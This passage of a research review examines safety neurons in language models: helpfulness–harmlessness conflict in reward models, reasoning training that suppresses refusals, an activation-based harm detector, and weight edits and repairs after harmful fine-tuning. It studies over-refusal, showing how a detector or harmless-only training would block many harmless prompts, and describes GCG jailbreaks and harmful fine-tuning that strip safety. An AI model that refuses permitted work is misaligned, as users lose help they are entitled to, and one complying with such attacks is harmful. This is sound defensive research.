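Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested a similar idea with some of the missing controls. Reward models score answers rather than write them, and developers use the scores to train chat models. The researchers trained 54 reward models from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of fairly small language models. Some learned only from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, some only from the harmless part, and the rest from both.

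The table shows this trade-off in the models' average accuracy on XSTest, which includes both harmless questions that sound dangerous and questions that a model should refuse.

| Training data | Should answer | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 6% | 99% |
| Helpful only | 91% | 12% |
| Both | 64% | 86% |

On innocent questions, the harmless-only models almost always preferred the wrong response. The models trained on both kinds of data fell well short of the best score in each column, but were much closer to it than to the worst.

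Tanwar and Atanasova next took the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in each model. The helpful and harmless lists shared about 50% of their combined neurons. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer shared 30%, compared with about 5% expected without matching the layers. The safety neurons in the Tsinghua result are also concentrated in certain layers, so some overlap with helpfulness neurons would follow from that alone.

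Even the difference between 50% and 30% may simply reflect neurons that are highly active on almost any text. All the models being compared began as the same pretrained model, so these neurons would appear on both lists. The researchers also ranked neurons by changes in activation, similar to the Tsinghua method, but removing the neurons selected this way had less effect.

In the models trained on both kinds of data, setting the shared neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons on only one of the lists lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons matter for both kinds of task, but very active neurons might matter for almost any task.

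The patching experiment is more informative. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, once from the helpful model and once from the harmless one. They scored a task +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average on safety tasks was −0.5 for the shared neurons, compared with +0.375 for both random neurons and neurons found on only one list. So the helpful and harmless models did activate the shared neurons in conflicting ways, which wasn't true of the neurons on only one list. (IA)³ can't be the reason, because the researchers trained all the weights.

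On helpfulness tasks, however, the average was only −0.04, against +0.09 for random neurons. This is a problem for the explanation, which is meant to account for lost helpfulness. The safety result also comes from only eight groups of tasks, and it may not apply to large models that write answers.

The conflict may also begin in the data. On an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, models trained only on helpfulness data chose the better answer 87% of the time. Models trained only on harmlessness data did so 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On one set of trick questions, where the worse answer looks helpful, the helpfulness models scored 23% and the harmlessness models 74%. Training on the two datasets evidently produced almost opposite preferences. A model trained on both has to compromise, and this may happen in the shared neurons even if they aren't what makes the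 compromise necessary.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the method. In *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Ren-Wei Liang and colleagues (2025) learned the preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and merged them when the model was in use. This let them adjust the balance smoothly and improve helpfulness without making the model excessively cautious.

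### When training for reasoning weakens safety

Training a model for ability can also make it less safe. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in long written steps, often answer harmful requests that the original model would have refused. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, investigated whether reasoning training destroys the original safety mechanisms or only suppresses them.

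In a talk on *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang described two results that favor suppression. A simple change to the prompt made a reasoning model somewhat safer, though it reasoned less well. Removing neurons associated with reasoning also sharply reduced the rate of harmful answers, while removing random neurons did not. But the damaged model may simply have been less able to give harmful help, a concern that also applies to the isolated circuit in *SafeSeek*.

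The repair is more convincing evidence that most of the safety mechanism survived. The researchers' method, SafeReAct, adds small trainable matrices (LoRA adapters) to a few layers and adjusts the model's internal representations of harmful prompts. It needs no examples of safe answers. In four reasoning models it greatly improved safety without reducing reasoning performance, and it also worked on models specialized for medicine and finance. Wang reported no significant increase in refusals of harmless prompts. A repair this small probably could not have rebuilt safety from nothing.

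This supports the general idea that different kinds of training can compete inside a model, but not the specific claim about shared neurons. In the Tsinghua experiments, reasoning training and safety training changed largely different neurons. One set can still override the other because both add to the same residual stream, where a strong push toward solving the problem can outweigh a weaker push toward refusing. The repair's success also suggests that a model can have both reasoning and safety if training teaches it when to use each.

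Where safety and helpfulness share neurons, developers may be able to reduce the overlap. Zhao and colleagues separated safety neurons from "foundation" neurons, which support a model's general abilities, and found that models then kept more of their safety after later fine-tuning.

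## Predicting unsafe answers before they are written, and other uses

If safety neurons influence how a model answers, their activations might show that an answer will be harmful before the model has written any of it. Chen and colleagues built a detector on this idea and presented it as a preliminary application of their findings.

### How the detector works

The detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Building it takes four steps:

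1. The model answers a set of prompts, writing up to 128 tokens for each.
2. The cost model scores every answer. A prompt gets the label "harmful" if its answer scores above 0, and "safe" otherwise.
3. The researchers record the activations of the chosen safety neurons at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to write.
4. They fit the classifier to predict the labels from those activations.

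For a new prompt, the classifier computes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_i w_i a_i\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from the fitting. If the probability is above one half, the system refuses and the model writes nothing.

The labels describe the model's own answers, not the requests. For example, the Llama2 SFT model refused to help steal an ambulance, so that prompt would count as safe for this model. An ideal detector would let the prompt through for the model to refuse. The same prompt would count as harmful for a base model that explained how to steal the ambulance.

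Chen and colleagues contrast their detector with Llama Guard, a 2023 language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard can check prompts as well as responses, as Xuan, Mao and colleagues point out in *ShieldHead*, so screening before generation was not new. Chen and colleagues, however, describe it as checking text that a model has already generated, and *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) also lists it under output moderation. The Tsinghua detector's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Llama Guard adds a second model with billions of parameters to a chatbot, while the detector uses numbers the chatbot already computes and needs only one multiplication per neuron.

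According to *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, safety training can be superficial and lose its effect after the first few tokens of an answer. This is a drawback for a detector that reads only the last prompt token, because it has to predict that change, while a check on the finished text can detect it directly.

### Safety neurons against random neurons

To test whether the detector works on unfamiliar prompts, the Tsinghua group trained it on Llama2's activations for BeaverTails and tested it on four other datasets. They compared safety neurons with random neurons, matching the number in each layer, and with random neurons from the last layer only, which might be informative because they are closest to the model's output. The last row of the table shows the results of always predicting the more common label. All figures are accuracies from the 2024 version,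 and those for random neurons are averaged over five draws.

| Neurons used | JailBreakLLMs | HarmBench | HH-RLHF-Harmless | RedTeam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 safety | 78.2% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| 150 random, matched by layer | 74.4% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| 150 random, last layer | 76.4% | 69.0% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 75.4% |
| 1,500 safety | 80.5% | 72.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
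| 1,500 random, matched by layer | 80.8% | 69.1% | 83.4% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| 1,500 random, last layer | 79.9% | 69.8% | 82.6% | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| None (most common label) | 54.6% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 61.5% |

(The 2024 version gives the last average as 65.8%, apparently by repeating the RedTeam figure.)

The detector is clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label, and 150 neurons give nearly the full accuracy. But using safety neurons instead of random ones adds little. With 1,500 neurons, the safety neurons beat layer-matched random neurons by 0.6 points on average, and the random neurons were slightly better on three of the four sets. The average advantage comes entirely from HarmBench, where the safety neurons were 3.4 points better, a difference of at most 14 of its 400 prompts.

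The evidence for safety neurons is stronger with 150 neurons, where they lead the layer-matched ones by 6.8 points on HarmBench and 3.8 on JailBreakLLMs, though the two groups are about level on the other two sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons encode more information about the safety of the coming answer. It would be more accurate to say that they encode it slightly more compactly, since a larger random sample holds about as much information.

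This contrasts with the patching experiments, in which 20,000 random neurons had no visible effect. Both results can hold because patching works only through differences between the models, while a neuron that responds to words about weapons can help predict a harmful answer even if safety training barely changed it. The detector's accuracy therefore mainly shows that information about the coming answer is available throughout the model, and is not further evidence that safety neurons are special.

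It is also unclear what kind of information the classifier uses. A linear classifier could reach fairly high accuracy by detecting the topic of a prompt or the style of a jailbreak, without forecasting the model's behavior. A good baseline would be a classifier given only the text of the prompt. If it also reached 79%, there would be little reason to read activations.

### Wrongly refused prompts

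At 79.4% accuracy, the detector misjudges about 206 of every 1,000 prompts. The consequences depend on which kind of mistake it makes. Suppose 385 of the 1,000 prompts would lead to harmful answers and 615 to safe ones. If every mistake is a missed harmful answer, the detector catches only 179 of the 385 but causes no needless refusals. If every mistake is a false alarm, it catches all 385 but also blocks about a third of the 615 safe answers.

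The 2024 version doesn't break down the detector's mistakes by type. It also doesn't test the detector on ordinary requests, since all five prompt sets consist of attempts to provoke harmful answers. The prompts counted as "safe" are usually provocations that the model handled well, so the results give little indication of how the detector would classify a harmless question about killing a frozen computer process.

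False alarms matter much more in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 prompts would lead to harmful answers, and a detector correctly classifies 80% of the harmful prompts and 80% of the harmless ones. It would stop 800 of the 1,000 harmful answers but refuse 19,800 harmless prompts, so about 96% of its refusals would be mistakes.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the detector as a safeguard for Mistral, Llama2 and Gemma. They trained it on HH-RLHF-Harmless, let it refuse prompts, and averaged the cost scores of the answers it allowed. The average improved for the SFT models on all the test sets, and the aligned models became even safer.

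The improvement shows that the detector refuses riskier prompts more often than safer ones, since refusing at random would leave the average about the same. But the measure doesn't penalize refusing too much. Suppose four answers have cost scores of 12, 4, −6 and −10, which average 0. A perfect detector refuses the first two, leaving an average of −8. A detector that also refuses the third, which was safe, gets a better average, −10.

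The cost model supplies both the labels and the final scores. If it consistently scores some kind of harmful answer as safe, the detector learns to allow such answers, and the evaluation then counts them as successes. Human ratings of a sample of the allowed and refused answers would reveal this. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* presents detecting unsafe outputs as an application of its findings, but without a false-refusal rate, the case for using the detector as the only safeguard is weak.

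A detector that needs little compute may be more useful as the first of two stages. Anthropic has studied systems in which a lightweight filter passes inputs that are almost certainly safe and sends the rest to a stronger classifier that needs more compute. The filters it considered included probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, much like the Tsinghua detector. A false alarm uses some extra compute, but the user still gets an answer if the second classifier approves. Missed harmful prompts are more serious because they never reach the second stage. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for raising the alarm, and the Tsinghua detector's accuracy at a threshold of one half doesn't show how well it would do at a lower one.

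### Changing the weights instead of running two models

The detector needs an aligned model only once, to rank the neurons, whereas dynamic activation patching needs it for every token. This makes patching a poor basis for a product, since anyone who has the aligned model could use it directly. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to obtain the right activations without safety training.

A developer could instead strengthen neurons that already promote refusals. Doubling a neuron's value vector has the same direct effect as doubling its activation. The developer can make that change once in the weights, and the model then runs with no extra computation.

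Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, did this in six chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Guanaco and Qwen families. They started with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to explain how to make a "bomb" and the same request with "model". For each layer they took the average residual stream while the model answered the harmful prompts and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. The difference is a refusal direction $d$. They then scored each MLP neuron by how far it pushes the residual stream in that direction during answers to harmful prompts:

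$$c_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar a_i\,(v_i \cdot d)\big].$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation over an answer and $v_i$ is its value vector. The neurons with the highest scores count as safety neurons.

Unlike the Tsinghua change score, this ranking depends on what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as how active it is, and it requires only one model, provided that model already refuses some harmful requests. A neuron that safety training hardly changed can still rank high if it pushes strongly toward refusal, so the two methods could select quite different neurons from the same model.

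Chu and colleagues also looked for attention heads that attend to the harmful word in the prompt and heads that push toward refusal during the answer. They propose that the first kind detects the harm, the safety neurons carry and strengthen the signal, and the second kind turns it into a refusal. To support this, they zeroed out up to 5% of the heads or 3% of the neurons. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' contribution, and removing the safety neurons weakened it more.

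Scaling the weights of any one of the three groups made the models safer, and scaling all three helped considerably more. The researchers tested this with GCG, an attack that searches for characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Under this attack, the average share of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe rose from 43.2% to 69.7% across the six models. Accuracy on four tests of ability fell by an average of 1.7%.

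That is a large gain for a change that requires no training, though about three in ten attacks still succeeded. Only part of the gain comes from neurons. The accuracy tests also do not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, an obvious risk when pushing it harder toward refusal.

### Repair after harmful fine-tuning

Located neurons may also help when a model has lost its safety training. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples can undo much of the model's safety. Zhao and colleagues trained the neurons they had located to improve safety. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, AAAI 2025) instead repairs the model after fine-tuning by transplanting weights, with no further training.

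Their method first makes an exaggerated version of the safe model. If $W_0$ stands for the weights after supervised fine-tuning and $W_a$ for the weights after safety training, the reference model has the weights

$$W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0.$$

A weight that safety training raised from 1.0 to 1.2 becomes 1.3 in the reference model when $\beta$ is 0.5. The reference model's weights thus move further in the direction that safety training moved them.

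The researchers then look for the parts of the reference model that matter most for safety. They compress each of its LoRA matrices while keeping the outputs on a set of safety examples as close as possible to the originals, then select the 20% of entries with the largest values. They call these entries neurons. Finally, they compare the selected entries with the same entries in the customer's model, layer by layer. In layers that have drifted far from the reference, they replace the selected entries with the reference values. They leave all other entries unchanged.

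They tested this on Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of classifying movie reviews by sentiment. Between 1% and 30% of the examples were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers, as judged by a trained moderation model.

| Harmful examples | Without repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 72.9% | 30.5% |
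| 30% | 73.8% | 27.3% |

The average fell from 61.1% to 22.8%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 95%. SafeLoRA, an earlier repair method that works on whole layers, lowered the average only to 53.1%. The repair also worked on a model fine-tuned for school mathematics, where the share of harmful answers fell from 53.2% to 15.4% and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%.

The reference model seems essential. When Yi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone for the original safety training, the repair lowered the share of harmful answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%. With KTO, a method that trains on preferences, the share fell from 55.1% to 17.0%. The choice of neurons may matter less, since two other ways of ranking them identified largely the same damaged layers.

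Yi and colleagues cite the Tsinghua work as a reason to look for safety at the level of neurons, but they use their own ranking, and Chu and colleagues use a third. These results support the broader idea that editing selected parts of a model can make it safer, but they don't show that change scores are a good way to select those parts.

This kind of knowledge can also help attackers, and Chen and colleagues warn that it could lead to models whose harmful behavior is harder to notice.
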